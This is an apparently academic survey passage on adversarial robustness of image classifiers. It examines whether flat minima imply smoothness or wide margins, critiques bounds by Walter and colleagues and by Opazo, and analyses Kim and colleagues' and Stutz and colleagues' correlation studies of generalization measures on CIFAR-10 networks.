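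## Does a flat minimum make a classifier smooth or give it a wide margin?

In a network's first layer, any change to the image has the same effect as some change to the weights. A network at a flat minimum, which tolerates weight changes, might therefore also tolerate attacks.

### An attack as a weight change

Suppose the first layer multiplies the image $x$ by a matrix $W$. Because $x^\top x = \|x\|^2$,

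$$W(x+\delta) = Wx + W\delta\,\frac{x^\top x}{\|x\|^2} = \Big(W + \frac{W\delta x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\Big)x.$$

The attacked image with the old weights gives the same output as the benign image with the new weights, in this layer and every later one. The weight change has size $\|W\delta\|/\|x\|$, which is at most $\|W\|\,\|\delta\|/\|x\|$. The size of the change relative to $W$ is therefore at most $\|\delta\|/\|x\|$, as long as the same matrix norm is used for the change and for $W$.

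In the linear example from the earlier sections, $w = (2,-1)$, $x = (0.5, 0.2)$ and the attack is $\delta = (-0.1, 0.1)$. The equivalent weights, about $(1.48, -1.21)$, give the benign image the same margin of 0.5 that the attacked image has under $w$. The relative change in the weights is 0.25, just under the limit of 0.26.

On CIFAR-10, an attack that changes all $d$ pixel values by $8/255$ has length $0.031\sqrt{d}$, and an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5 has length $0.5\sqrt{d}$. The ratio of these lengths is about 0.06, so the attack corresponds to a change of at most about 6% in the first layer's weights. Stutz and colleagues measured average-case flatness with random weight changes of up to 50% and worst-case flatness with changes of up to 0.075%.

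The identity requires the first layer to be fully connected. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter to every patch of the image, so one change to that filter generally can't reproduce a different perturbation in each patch. The 6% is therefore only a rough guide for a ResNet.

### Why tolerating weight changes is not enough

A flatness measure applies one weight change to many images, but an attacker chooses a new perturbation for each image. Suppose each of 100 training images has a different single pixel set to 1 and all the others at 0. A linear classifier with a weight of $+1$ on the pixels set in class $+1$ images and $-1$ on those set in class $-1$ images gives every image a margin of 1. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.02 can lower each margin by $100 \times 0.02 = 2$, so every image is misclassified. By the identity, each attack has the same effect as a 20%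 weight change, but the change is different for each image. The worst 20% change shared by all the images lowers each margin by only 0.2. It raises the average loss by 0.06, while the attacks raise it by 1.0.

The worst-case radius is also too small. A limit of 0.075% allows an input change of about $0.00075 \times 0.5$ per pixel, or a tenth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. The usual attack radius is about 84 times larger.

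The 50% radius for random changes covers less than it seems to, because a random change seldom lines up with any particular image. In a fully connected layer with $d$ inputs, a random change moves the output for a given image about as far as a change $\sqrt{d}$ times smaller that lines up with that image. With 3,072 inputs, a 50% random change is therefore equivalent to a lined-up change of about 0.9%, compared with up to 6% for the attack. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) describes a similar effect in wide networks, where random noise of a fixed length changes each weight less and hardly affects the output.

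We can't infer robustness from the flatness of the robust loss, because even a very vulnerable network counts as flat if its robust loss barely rises when the weights change. The inference has to start from the flatness of the benign loss.

### Relative flatness

The same identity works in later layers. Write the network as $g(W\phi(x))$, where $\phi(x)$ is the vector of features entering the last layer and $g$ is the softmax. For any matrix $A$,

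$$W\big(\phi(x) + A\phi(x)\big) = (W + WA)\,\phi(x).$$

*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) splits the ordinary generalization gap into two parts. The first measures how well the training examples, together with small neighbourhoods around their features, represent the data. The second is the average rise in loss when the features move within those neighbourhoods. Relative flatness approximates this second part. It combines the curvature of the loss with the size of the weights, so rescaling the layers doesn't change it.

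The result assumes that the weights are at a local minimum and that the correct label stays the same near each example's features. It also averages over random movements of the features, so it doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker who chooses the worst movement.

### What the flatness guarantee proves

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, a paper accepted at the ICLR 2026 conference, extended this approach to attacks. They use a simpler upper bound on relative flatness, which they call relative sharpness because a higher value means a sharper minimum. For cross-entropy and a single example, it is

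$$\kappa = \|W\|^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H) = \|W\|^2\,\|\phi(x)\|^2 \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j(1-p_j),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian with respect to the last layer's weights. The sum is 0.5 when two classes have a probability of 50% each, but only 0.02 when they have 99% and 1%. The true label doesn't appear anywhere in the formula, so a confident mistake scores as low as a confident correct answer.

Their main bound assumes that images have length at most 1, that the features have length at least $r$, and that the feature extractor $\phi$ has a Lipschitz constant of $L$. With $m$ features and the weights at a minimum, it states that

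$$\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) \;\le\; \frac{L^2\|\delta\|^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa + \frac{KmL^6\|\delta\|^3}{24r^3},$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and lengths are Euclidean. The first term comes from the curvature, and the second allows for changes in curvature away from the example. Even if $\kappa$ falls to zero, the second term remains. For a tolerated rise in loss of $t$, the guaranteed radius therefore can't exceed

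$$\frac{r}{L}\Big(\frac{24\,t}{KmL^3}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has $K = 10$ and $m = 512$. Dividing the images by $\sqrt{3072}$ brings them within length 1 and makes the usual attack at most 0.031 long. Without bias terms, $r$ can't exceed $L$, so for $t = 0.5$ the radius is at most $0.13/L$, even at a perfectly flat minimum. With $L = 10$, that is 0.013, less than half the attack's maximum length. Walter and colleagues say they don't intend the bound as a tight practical guarantee.

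They also report that the radius shrinks in proportion to $\kappa^{-1/3}$ as sharpness grows, but in the October 2025 preprint this result comes from dividing a cubic equation by the wrong coefficient. Solving the inequality directly gives a radius of about $(r/L)\sqrt{2t/\kappa}$ when the curvature term dominates. The mistake doesn't affect the limit for a flat minimum.

### Flat basins and confident mistakes

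Walter and colleagues varied sharpness without retraining by multiplying the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. This changes a network's confidence but none of its predictions. They tested four architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all trained without attacks, and tracked the loss over 25 attack steps of length 0.001.

Larger scaling factors gave smaller rises in loss. With a factor of 50, the loss on an image stayed almost constant for many steps and then rose abruptly. This flat basin was wider for images with lower sharpness, although the correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100. In the two-class case, the abrupt rise occurs because the loss with scaling factor $s$ is $\log(1+e^{-sm})$, which for large $s$ stays near zero until the logit margin $m$ is almost zero. As $s$ grows, the width of the basin therefore approaches the distance to the decision boundary along the attack's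 path, and scaling doesn't move that boundary.

The whole path was at most 0.025 long, while the usual attack on CIFAR-10 can have a Euclidean length of 1.74. Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness gives local robustness too limited to prevent misclassification in practice.

They repeated the experiment on an adversarially trained ResNet, with a path 20 times as long, and found basins about 20 times as wide. Yet the more robust network was slightly sharper as measured by the Hessian trace, which was about 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the normally trained network. They attribute this to the more robust network's lower confidence.

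In another experiment, they scaled the last layer of a normally trained ResNet-18 by up to 100. Its accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 0% to 93%, the same as its benign accuracy. But the adversarial examples found for the original network still fooled every scaled version, so the network was no more robust. Scaling had made the gradients useless to PGD, the failure that Croce and Hein described.

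Walter and colleagues also measured sharpness during a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of $8/255$. Sharpness rose to a peak near the decision boundary, where the network was least certain, then fell almost to zero as the network became confident in the wrong class. They call this flat region the Uncanny Valley. The same rise and fall appeared in four earlier layers of a WideResNet and in example attacks on three language models. In a preliminary test, a single threshold on sharpness separated benign from adversarial images with 92% accuracy.

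The valley is flat only in that it has little curvature. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is $p - e_y$, where $e_y$ is 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. When the network assigns nearly all probability to a wrong class, the length of this gradient is close to its maximum of $\sqrt{2}$. The loss there is steep and nearly linear, whereas Walter and colleagues describe a region where gradients nearly vanish. The same point can count as sharp under measures based on the rise in loss itself, as the confidently misclassified example in the previous section did under worst-case flatness.

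### The missing first-order term

Opazo challenged the proof of this guarantee in a September 2026 preprint, *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*. At a minimum of the average training loss, the gradients of the individual examples cancel out, but each can be nonzero. Walter and colleagues' bound drops the gradient term for every example, so it can miss the largest part of the rise in loss.

Opazo's counterexample has three training examples with the same input, $x = 1$, two from class 1 and one from class 0. The best classifier gives class 1 a probability of 2/3. Changing the input to 0.99 raises the loss on a class 1 example by 0.00232, more than 210 times the 0.000011 that the bound allows. If the loss may rise by at most 0.0001, the bound certifies a radius of 0.03, but a change of 0.01 raises the loss by 23 times that limit.

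This example depends on contradictory labels, but fitting every label confidently wouldn't solve the problem. As the probability of the true class approaches 1, the gradient and the curvature shrink at the same rate, so the gradient term still dominates for small perturbations.

Opazo's replacement keeps the gradient. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and let $D$ be the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. For any change $u$ to the features $h$,

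$$\ell(h+u) - \ell(h) \;\le\; \|g\|\,\|u\| + \frac{D^2}{8}\|u\|^2.$$

The last term holds because the curvature in any direction is the variance, under the predicted probabilities, of the class weights in that direction. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, so the curvature is never more than $D^2/4$. Setting the right-hand side equal to $t$ gives a certified radius in feature space of

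$$\frac{2t}{\|g\| + \sqrt{\|g\|^2 + D^2t/2}},$$

and dividing it by the feature extractor's Lipschitz constant gives a radius for the image. In the counterexample, the certified radius falls from 0.03 to 0.00043. The new certificate doesn't need a minimum at all, flat or sharp. It relies on the gradient, the Lipschitz constant and the distances between class weights, so it is a smoothness guarantee.

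Opazo tested the bound on five CIFAR-10 ResNets with 2,048 test images, moving the features in the direction of the gradient. When the features moved by up to 0.3% of their length, the loss rose by more than the curvature term for every network and image. The new bound held in all 71,680 measurements. It was nearly exact for the smallest movements, but typically 38 times too high for movements of 1%. The tests left out the cubic term in Walter and colleagues' bound, which can be very large in a real network, so only the counterexample shows that their full bound fails.

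### The same classifier with a different sharpness

Opazo's other objection is that adding the same vector to every class's weights can make the $\|W\|^2$ in $\kappa$ arbitrarily large without changing the probabilities, because it shifts all the logits equally. For example, a two-class classifier with weights $(1,-0.5)$ and $(-1,0.5)$ has $\|W\|^2 = 2.5$. The equivalent classifier with weights $(2,-1)$ and $(0,0)$ has $\|W\|^2 = 5$, so its relative sharpness is twice as high. Subtracting the average weight vector from every class removes the ambiguity. Petzka and colleagues' original measure doesn't have this problem.

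The ambiguity was small in networks as trained. In five ResNets, the uncorrected measure started 10% to 12% above the corrected one and moved closer to it during training. The ambiguity matters more when the measure is part of the training loss, as in a 2025 study by Ting Han and colleagues, which examined whether flatness affects when networks begin to generalize.

Opazo made 45 pairs of networks with identical predictions, shifting the weights of one network in each pair so that its measured sharpness was 100 times as high as the other's. After one training step with the uncorrected measure, the predictions differed in every pair. In five CIFAR-10 ResNets, the largest difference in a predicted probability was at least 0.99. With the corrected measure, the predictions in each pair still matched, apart from rounding errors.

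In longer CIFAR-10 runs, networks trained with the uncorrected measure were on average 10.6 percentage points less accurate than the control networks. They gained 11.9 points after Opazo removed the measure from training and changed the optimizer settings as scheduled. Training with the measure therefore seems to suppress generalization reversibly, but the experiments don't establish that sharpness is the cause. Two corrected versions met the study's criterion for delayed generalization in only one and two of five runs, respectively, and results on modular addition were inconclusive. Opazo didn't measure robustness to attack in any of the training experiments.

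### Which implications hold

The first-layer identity does show one way that flatness implies robustness. If no first-layer change of relative size $\xi$ raises the benign loss on an example $x$ by more than $t$, then no attack of length up to $\xi\|x\|$ can raise the loss on that example by more than $t$. This result requires a fully connected first layer, and checking its condition requires a separate worst-case search for each example.

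Flatness can also imply a small input gradient. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) uses the fact that the output's gradients with respect to the first layer and the image share a factor. For an output $f$, this gives

$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W f\|.$$

If the network fits every training label exactly under the squared loss, the Hessian trace is proportional to the average squared gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights. A small trace then implies small input gradients at the training examples, provided that $\|W\|/\|x\|$ is not large. Under cross-entropy, a small trace does not imply small input gradients, because high confidence alone can make the curvature of the loss vanish.

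A wide margin and a small Lipschitz constant guarantee robustness, as the section on smoothness showed, but they guarantee flatness only under an extra condition. For example, if one hidden unit computes $100x$, another computes $99x$, and the output is their difference, then the output is $x$. At $x = 1$ the margin is 1, and an attack that changes the input by 0.1 lowers it only to 0.9, but changing the first-layer weights by 10% can lower it to −18.9. *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (2022) rules out such cases by also limiting how fast the output changes with the weights. Its theorem gives a radius, found by taking the margin, subtracting the most that the attack can reduce it, and dividing the result by twice that limit. Within this radius, and within the region where the limits hold, no combination of attack and weight change alters the prediction on a training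 example.

Without such conditions, each of these implications fails.

| Claim | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| A flat minimum makes a classifier robust | For the 100 one-pixel images, the worst shared 20% weight change raises the loss by 0.06, but attacks of equivalent size raise it by 1.0 |
| A flat minimum makes a classifier smooth | Multiplying the linear example's weights by 10 lowers worst-case flatness from 0.044 to 0.014, but raises the Lipschitz constant from 3 to 30 |
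| A flat minimum gives a wide input margin | Scaling up a ResNet-18's last layer lowers its sharpness, but the original adversarial examples still work |
| A smooth classifier has a wide margin | A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same scores is perfectly smooth, but wrong on 90% of them |
| A wide input margin makes a classifier smooth | The linear example has an input margin of 0.27 whether its Lipschitz constant is 3 or 30 |
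| A smooth classifier with a wide margin is at a flat minimum | The network that computes $100x - 99x$ tolerates an attack of 0.1, but not a 10% weight change |

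## Which measures track the gap across many trained models?

Flatness, smoothness and a wide margin don't guarantee one another, so researchers have to compare each one separately with the gaps of trained networks. Kim and colleagues did this for 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks and found that wider margins and smoother outputs on the training images went with larger gaps, the opposite of what the theory would suggest. Most of this pattern probably comes from how closely each network fits its attacked training images.

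### The 1,344 networks

Kim and colleagues trained one network for every possible combination of eight settings.

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-10, WideResNet-34-10 |
| Training method | Standard (no attack), AT, TRADES, MART |
| PGD steps in training | 1, 10 |
| Optimizer | SGD, AWP |
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128, 256 |
| Data augmentation | None, random crops and flips |
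| Extra training images | No, yes |
| Early stopping | No, yes |

SGD is ordinary stochastic gradient descent. AWP, adversarial weight perturbation, shifts the weights in a direction that increases the loss before computing each update. A full grid would contain 1,536 networks, but standard training uses no attack, so it has no PGD steps to vary. It therefore contributes 192 networks, while each adversarial method contributes 384.

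Kim and colleagues used an attack budget of 8/255 and measured both training and test error with PGD10. They computed every measure on the whole training set. They usually computed measures that depend on the images twice, once on benign images and once on PGD10 examples.

### Three ways to score a measure

The scoring method comes from research on ordinary training. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared 40 measures on more than 10,000 networks trained without attacks. Their basic score is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that the measure and the gap rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A positive τ means that networks with higher values of the measure tend to have larger gaps.

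A high τ can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues imagined a measure that detects a network's depth perfectly and otherwise guesses at random. Among their networks, it would reach τ = 0.36 just because depth affects the gap. They therefore also computed τ in small groups of networks that differ in only one setting:

$$\psi_k = \text{average of } \tau \text{ over all groups that differ only in setting } k.$$

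For batch size, each group contains four networks that differ only in that setting. The depth detector can order networks only in groups where depth varies. Its average over all of Jiang and colleagues' settings would be 0.11.

Kim and colleagues added a score that does the reverse, keeping one setting fixed and letting all the others vary:

$$\pi_k = \text{average, over the values of setting } k, \text{ of } \tau \text{ among all networks with that value}.$$

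For the training method, this means computing τ separately among the standard, AT, TRADES and MART networks, then averaging the four results.

### Simpson's paradox

They added π because of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose three networks from standard training score 1, 2 and 3 on some measure and have gaps of 2, 1 and 0 points. Three AT networks score 4, 5 and 6 and have gaps of 50, 45 and 40 points. Within each group, a higher score always goes with a smaller gap, so τ is −1. But every AT network has a higher score and a larger gap than every standard network. Of the 15 pairs in the combined set, nine agree and six disagree, so τ is +0.2.

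*Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) studied networks from a competition on predicting generalization. In one task, a measure based on the layers' spectral norms fell as test accuracy rose, as theory predicts. Among networks of the same depth, however, the measure usually rose with accuracy, so the theory seemed correct only because the analysis combined different depths.

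Combining architectures also weakens a correlation among Kim and colleagues' networks, though less severely. The logarithm of the product of the layers' weight norms ranges from roughly 50 to 100 for ResNet-18 and from 140 to 200 for WideResNet-28-10. Its τ with the gap is only 0.18 across all architectures, but 0.37 when the architecture is fixed.

π has its own weakness. It fixes only one setting, so the other seven can still produce a Simpson's paradox within each group. ψ avoids this by comparing networks that differ in one respect, but averaging can hide a trend that exists in only some of the groups.

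### Why the standard deviations are so large

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues against judging measures by their average performance. It tests 24 measures on networks trained without attacks. Several did well on average, but for every measure there was some change of settings where it always predicted the wrong direction of change in the gap. Kim and colleagues therefore report the standard deviation of τ across groups alongside each ψ.

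These deviations are large, often between 0.5 and 1. Kim and colleagues attribute their size to the gap's sensitivity to training settings. In ordinary training, by contrast, modest changes in settings or stopping point hardly change generalization, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on the fragility of generalization measures. Rice and colleagues showed that under adversarial training, the stopping point alone can change robust test error by several points.

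But small groups would produce much of this spread anyway. The number of PGD steps has only two values, so each group is a pair of networks and its τ is either 1 or −1. The standard deviation must then be $\sqrt{1-\psi^2}$, which is close to 1 unless nearly all pairs agree. For the KL divergence, ψ is −0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.71, although the smoother network had the larger gap in about 85% of pairs. With four batch sizes, completely random orderings would give a standard deviation of 0.49, and with three architectures 0.64. Most of the reported values for those settings are in the same range. (For the other two-valued settings, the reported deviations are about 0.7 even when ψ is near zero. Pairs without ties can't produce this, so the grouping there must have been different or included ties.)

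A large standard deviation shows that the measure is unreliable for comparing two particular networks, but it doesn't make the average uncertain. Since 576 pairs differ only in the number of PGD steps, the standard error of ψ would be at most 0.04 if the pairs were independent.

### Wider margins and smoother outputs went with larger gaps

The table gives τ across all 1,344 networks, first with the gap and then with robust test accuracy.

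| Measure | A higher value means | τ with gap | τ with robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability margin, PGD | Wider margin | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Cross-entropy, PGD | Narrower margin | −0.78 | −0.58 |
| Probability margin, benign | Wider margin | 0.24 | −0.14 |
| Cross-entropy, benign | Narrower margin | −0.23 | 0.14 |
| Boundary thickness | Wider margin | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| KL divergence | Less smooth | −0.45 | −0.45 |
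| Local Lipschitz constant | Less smooth | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Input-gradient norm, benign | Less smooth | −0.42 | −0.17 |
| Input-gradient norm, PGD | Less smooth | −0.34 | −0.38 |

Kim and colleagues found larger gaps in networks with wider margins on attacked training images, and also in smoother networks. Their summary can suggest the opposite, because it says that margin and smoothness have "significant negative correlations" with the gap. Those correlations are for cross-entropy, which falls as margins widen, and for measures such as the KL divergence, which fall as a network gets smoother. The paper's appendix also attributes two negative correlations to the benign probability margin, but its own table lists them under benign cross-entropy.

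Networks with wide margins on PGD examples had larger gaps, but they also tended to be more robust on test images (τ = 0.60). Smoother networks, meaning those with a low local Lipschitz constant, also tended to have both larger gaps and higher robust test accuracy, and smoothness correlated more strongly with accuracy than with the gap. Kim and colleagues therefore reject the view that local smoothness itself harms robust generalization. They note that Yang and colleagues' earlier evidence for that view came from fewer than 20 networks and from measurements on test images alone.

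Jiang and colleagues had found the opposite for margins in ordinary training, where wider margins and lower cross-entropy went with slightly smaller gaps. An important difference between the studies is when training stopped. Jiang and colleagues trained every network until its cross-entropy reached about 0.01, because after a fixed number of passes through the data some networks fit it more closely than others, and cross-entropy alone then predicts the gap. Kim and colleagues couldn't easily use this rule, because TRADES and MART minimize different losses from AT. They trained their networks for 200 passes, except for those they stopped early.

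### How training fit could produce these results

The gap is robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy, so it can't be larger than robust training accuracy. A network that withstands the attack on 5% of its training images has a gap of at most 5 points. The networks that withstood PGD10 on every training image had at most 65% robust test accuracy, so their gaps were all at least 35 points. Any measure that ranks networks by how well they fit their attacked training images will therefore rank them fairly well by gap.

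The margin measures on PGD examples are nearly measures of training fit. An attack can succeed only if the true class has a probability of at most 1/2, so every robust training error adds at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the total cross-entropy. A network with an average PGD cross-entropy of 0.1 therefore withstands the attack on at least about 86% of its training images. The average probability margin also can't exceed robust training accuracy, because each misclassified example contributes zero or less and every other example contributes at most 1.

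The same explanation could apply to smoothness. In Li and Li's CIFAR-10 experiment, the loss around training images became smoother as training continued, so smoothness on the training set may indicate that the network has fitted those images closely. The lower bound on the gap in *Does Order Matter* is consistent with this, although it relies on noisy labels.

If training fit explains the correlations, those that come from networks with no robustness should shrink when those networks are left out. The remaining correlations should shrink when the comparison is between networks that fit their training data equally well. Both predictions can be checked using Kim and colleagues' additional analyses.

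### Leaving out the non-robust networks

The 192 networks from standard training have almost no robustness and therefore almost no gap. About a quarter of all pairs contain one of these networks and one adversarially trained network. If standard training always gave the smaller gap, a measure that ordered these pairs correctly and all other pairs at random would reach a τ of about 0.25 in absolute value. The benign probability margin (τ = 0.24) and the local Lipschitz constant (τ = −0.23) do no better.

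Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis using only networks with a PGD cross-entropy of at most 1.5. A classifier that gives all ten classes the same probability scores 2.3, so this limit excludes networks that learned little about attacked images. They also sorted all the networks into bins 0.1 wide by PGD cross-entropy, computed τ within each bin and averaged the results. The table shows τ with the gap in each case.

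| Measure | All networks | PGD cross-entropy ≤ 1.5 | Within bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability margin, PGD | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Cross-entropy, PGD | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.12 |
| Probability margin, benign | 0.24 | 0.63 | −0.02 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | −0.50 | 0.06 |
| KL divergence | −0.45 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | −0.23 | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| Input-gradient norm, benign | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.35 |
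| Input-gradient norm, PGD | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.12 |

The correlation between the local Lipschitz constant and the gap disappears among the more robust networks. It apparently came from non-robust networks, which are very unsmooth and have no gap, so it is little help in choosing between two networks that both resist attacks. The correlation for the KL divergence also weakens, from −0.45 to −0.31.

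Leaving out the non-robust networks has the opposite effect for the benign margin, raising τ from 0.24 to 0.63. Networks from standard training can have very wide margins on benign images but gaps close to zero, which obscured a strong trend among the other networks. This is similar to the invented example of Simpson's paradox, except that the trend within the group is positive here.

Restricting the set to networks below the threshold hardly changes the PGD margin's overall correlation with the gap, but it makes the correlation more consistent across training methods. With the method fixed, π is 0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.38 for all networks, and 0.77 with a standard deviation of 0.01 for those below the threshold. The larger standard deviation is about what would result if three methods had a τ of 0.8 and the fourth had a τ of zero. The fourth is probably standard training, because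 its networks' gaps are too similar to rank reliably. The PGD margin tracks the gap about equally well within each adversarial method, so its success doesn't depend on telling the training methods apart.

### Comparing networks with equal training fit

Networks in the same bin have nearly the same PGD cross-entropy, so their robust training errors should also be similar, and differences in their gaps should come mainly from robust test error. Within the bins, almost every margin and smoothness measure has a τ between −0.13 and 0.13, as the training-fit explanation predicts.

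Low correlations within bins of similar PGD cross-entropy are weaker evidence about the PGD margin than about the other measures. The PGD margin and PGD cross-entropy describe nearly the same property, so when one is held fixed, the other can vary only a little, and the correlation must be low whatever role margin plays. The smoothness measures can vary more at a given cross-entropy, but the correlations for the KL divergence and the local Lipschitz constant are still close to zero.

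The exception is the input-gradient norm on benign images, which has a τ of −0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.16 across bins. In about two-thirds of the pairs with similar training fit, the network with the larger gradient had the smaller gap. Training fit, at least as measured by cross-entropy, can't explain this correlation.

The gradient norm must contain information beyond the network's confidence on benign images. High confidence makes the gradient small, but it also lowers benign cross-entropy, whose τ within the bins is only 0.03. The other information might be about the training settings, since networks in a bin can still differ in training method, architecture and the use of extra data. Kim and colleagues also report a τ of −0.45 when the training method is fixed, but they don't fix the method and the cross-entropy together.

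They suggest that the result makes the input-gradient norm a valuable regularizer, a property to control during training. Gradient regularization usually penalizes large input gradients, but the networks with smaller gradients had larger gaps in this correlation. We can't infer from the correlation how deliberately changing a network's gradients would affect its gap.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that maximizing the margin beyond a certain point harms robust generalization. The networks that were most robust on test images had a PGD cross-entropy between 0.5 and 1.0 on the training set. Those with lower values were less robust, which is consistent with robust overfitting. But margin and training fit change together in these networks, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the wider margin caused the harm.

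### Why margin measures disagree

The PGD probability margin (τ = 0.79) and PGD cross-entropy (τ = −0.78) correlate with the gap in opposite directions only because the first rises and the second falls as a network gets better at classifying its attacked images. It is harder to explain why, among the more robust networks, τ is 0.76 for the PGD probability margin but −0.50 for boundary thickness, since a higher value of either is supposed to mean a wider margin.

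The likely reason is that a more confident network has a wider probability margin but a thinner boundary, as in the linear example from the section on margins. If confidence rises as a network fits its attacked training images more closely, both measures will track the gap, with opposite signs. Both correlations nearly vanish among networks in the same cross-entropy bin.

Thinner boundaries tended to go with larger gaps, as originally claimed. Across all networks, Kim and colleagues found a strong correlation only among those trained with AT, and they recommend thickness mainly for comparing AT networks. But when they excluded networks with a PGD cross-entropy above 1.5, π with the training method fixed was −0.61, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. Thickness therefore seems to work about as well for TRADES and MART as for AT once non-robust networks are excluded.

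The inverse squared 10th-percentile margin, computed on PGD examples, has a τ of 0.35 with the gap. This positive correlation probably arises because non-robust networks have both the lowest values and the smallest gaps, rather than because narrower margins go with larger gaps. Squaring removes the percentile's sign, so a non-robust network, with a percentile close to −1, gets a value close to 1, the lowest possible. A network with very wide margins on nearly all its attacked images gets the same value. Values are highest for networks whose percentile is near zero, which withstand the attack on about 90% of their training images. Among networks with a PGD cross-entropy of at most 1.5, τ is −0.01.

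### Combining measures

Kim and colleagues then used linear regression to predict the size of the gap, again using only networks with a PGD cross-entropy of at most 1.5. They started with PGD cross-entropy and added one other measure at a time. The best pair gives, in percentage points,

$$\text{predicted gap} = 57.32 - 23.87 \times (\text{PGD cross-entropy}) - 514.11 \times (\text{input-gradient norm}),$$

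where the gradient norm is the benign one. Raising cross-entropy by 0.1 lowers the predicted gap by 2.4 points, and raising the gradient norm by 0.01 lowers it by 5.1 points. The prediction has a τ of 0.81 with the actual gap. Kim and colleagues present this as an improvement of 0.18, but that is relative to the gradient norm alone. Compared with PGD cross-entropy alone, which reaches 0.76 in size, the improvement is 0.05.

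Combining PGD cross-entropy with the PGD probability margin raises τ only to 0.78. Cross-entropy has a positive coefficient in the combined formula, although on its own it is strongly negatively correlated with the gap. This can happen when two predictors carry nearly the same information, so the individual coefficients don't reliably show how each measure affects the gap.

A stricter test is to fit the formula on four-fifths of the networks and use it to rank the remaining fifth. Repeating this for each fifth gave the following averages.

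| Predictors | τ on held-out networks | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD cross-entropy | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| + input-gradient norm, benign | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| + a flatness measure on PGD examples | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| + input-gradient norm, PGD | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| All measures | 0.82 | 0.09 |

A formula using four measures predicts the gap on held-out networks as well as one using the whole set. The flatness measure among the four helps, even though most flatness measures correlated only weakly with the gap on their own. But all the networks come from the same grid of settings, so the held-out networks closely resemble those used for fitting. The test therefore doesn't show how well the formula would work for a new architecture or training method.

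Robust test accuracy was much harder to predict than the gap. $R^2$, the share of variance that the formula explains, was between 0.86 and 0.91 in the regressions for the gap but never exceeded 0.48 in the corresponding regressions for robust test accuracy. With the input-gradient norm, which improves predictions of the gap the most, $R^2$ for robust test accuracy was only 0.09, so this measure is nearly useless for finding the most robust network.

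The difference makes sense if the formulas mostly predict robust training accuracy, which is part of the gap. Suppose robust training accuracy is spread evenly between 40% and 100%, while robust test accuracy varies independently with a standard deviation of 5 points. Their variances are then 300 and 25. Training accuracy alone would explain $300/325 \approx 92\%$ of the variance in the gap, slightly more than the best regression did, even though it is unrelated to test accuracy in this example. Kim and colleagues don't include robust training accuracy among their measures, so their results don't show how much those measures would add to it.

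## Do flatter minima go with better robust generalization?

Flatter networks tended to be more robust on new images in two studies, but the studies disagree about the robust generalization gap. Stutz and colleagues found that networks at flatter minima had a much lower robust loss on test images. Kim and colleagues found that most flatness measures hardly tracked the gap, and that sharper networks sometimes had smaller gaps. In both studies, how closely a network fits its attacked training images may explain much of what flatness seems to predict.

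### Flatness during a single training run

Stutz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with AT on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs (passes through the training images), cutting the learning rate after epochs 60, 90 and 120. Robust overfitting began shortly after the first cut, and the minimum became sharper as the network overfitted. The average-case and worst-case flatness measures, which are higher for sharper minima, rose on test images along with the robust test loss. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian also rose.

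Adversarial training with adversarial weight perturbation, self-supervision or extra unlabelled images largely avoided both the overfitting and the sharper minimum. Whenever early stopping made a network more robust, it also gave a flatter minimum than training to the end.

With the smallest weight changes that Stutz and colleagues tried, ordinary fluctuations during training hid much of this increase. With the largest, worst-case flatness quickly became too high to be useful for comparing networks.

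A correlation within a single training run is weak evidence that flatness matters. After epoch 60, the robust training loss keeps falling and the robust test loss keeps rising, so anything else that changes steadily, even the epoch number, will correlate with both.

### Flatness across training methods

Comparing separately trained networks is a better test. Stutz and colleagues compared AT with its main variants and with many ways of regularizing it, usually at several settings each. They didn't use early stopping by default. Across all these networks, average-case flatness had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with robust test loss, where 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the rankings, was 0.87. For worst-case flatness, the Pearson correlation was only 0.54.

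The table shows seven of the 19 methods for which they give full results. Errors are percentages under AutoAttack, and a higher flatness value means a sharper minimum.

| Method | Robust error, training | Robust error, test | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT with unlabelled images | 43.2 | 48.9 | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| AT with AWP | 43.1 | 54.3 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| TRADES | 15.8 | 56.7 | 0.57 | 2.25 |
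| AT with Entropy-SGD | 46.1 | 58.6 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| AT with SiLU activations | 5.6 | 60.0 | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| AT with label smoothing | 8.0 | 61.2 | 0.65 | 2.72 |
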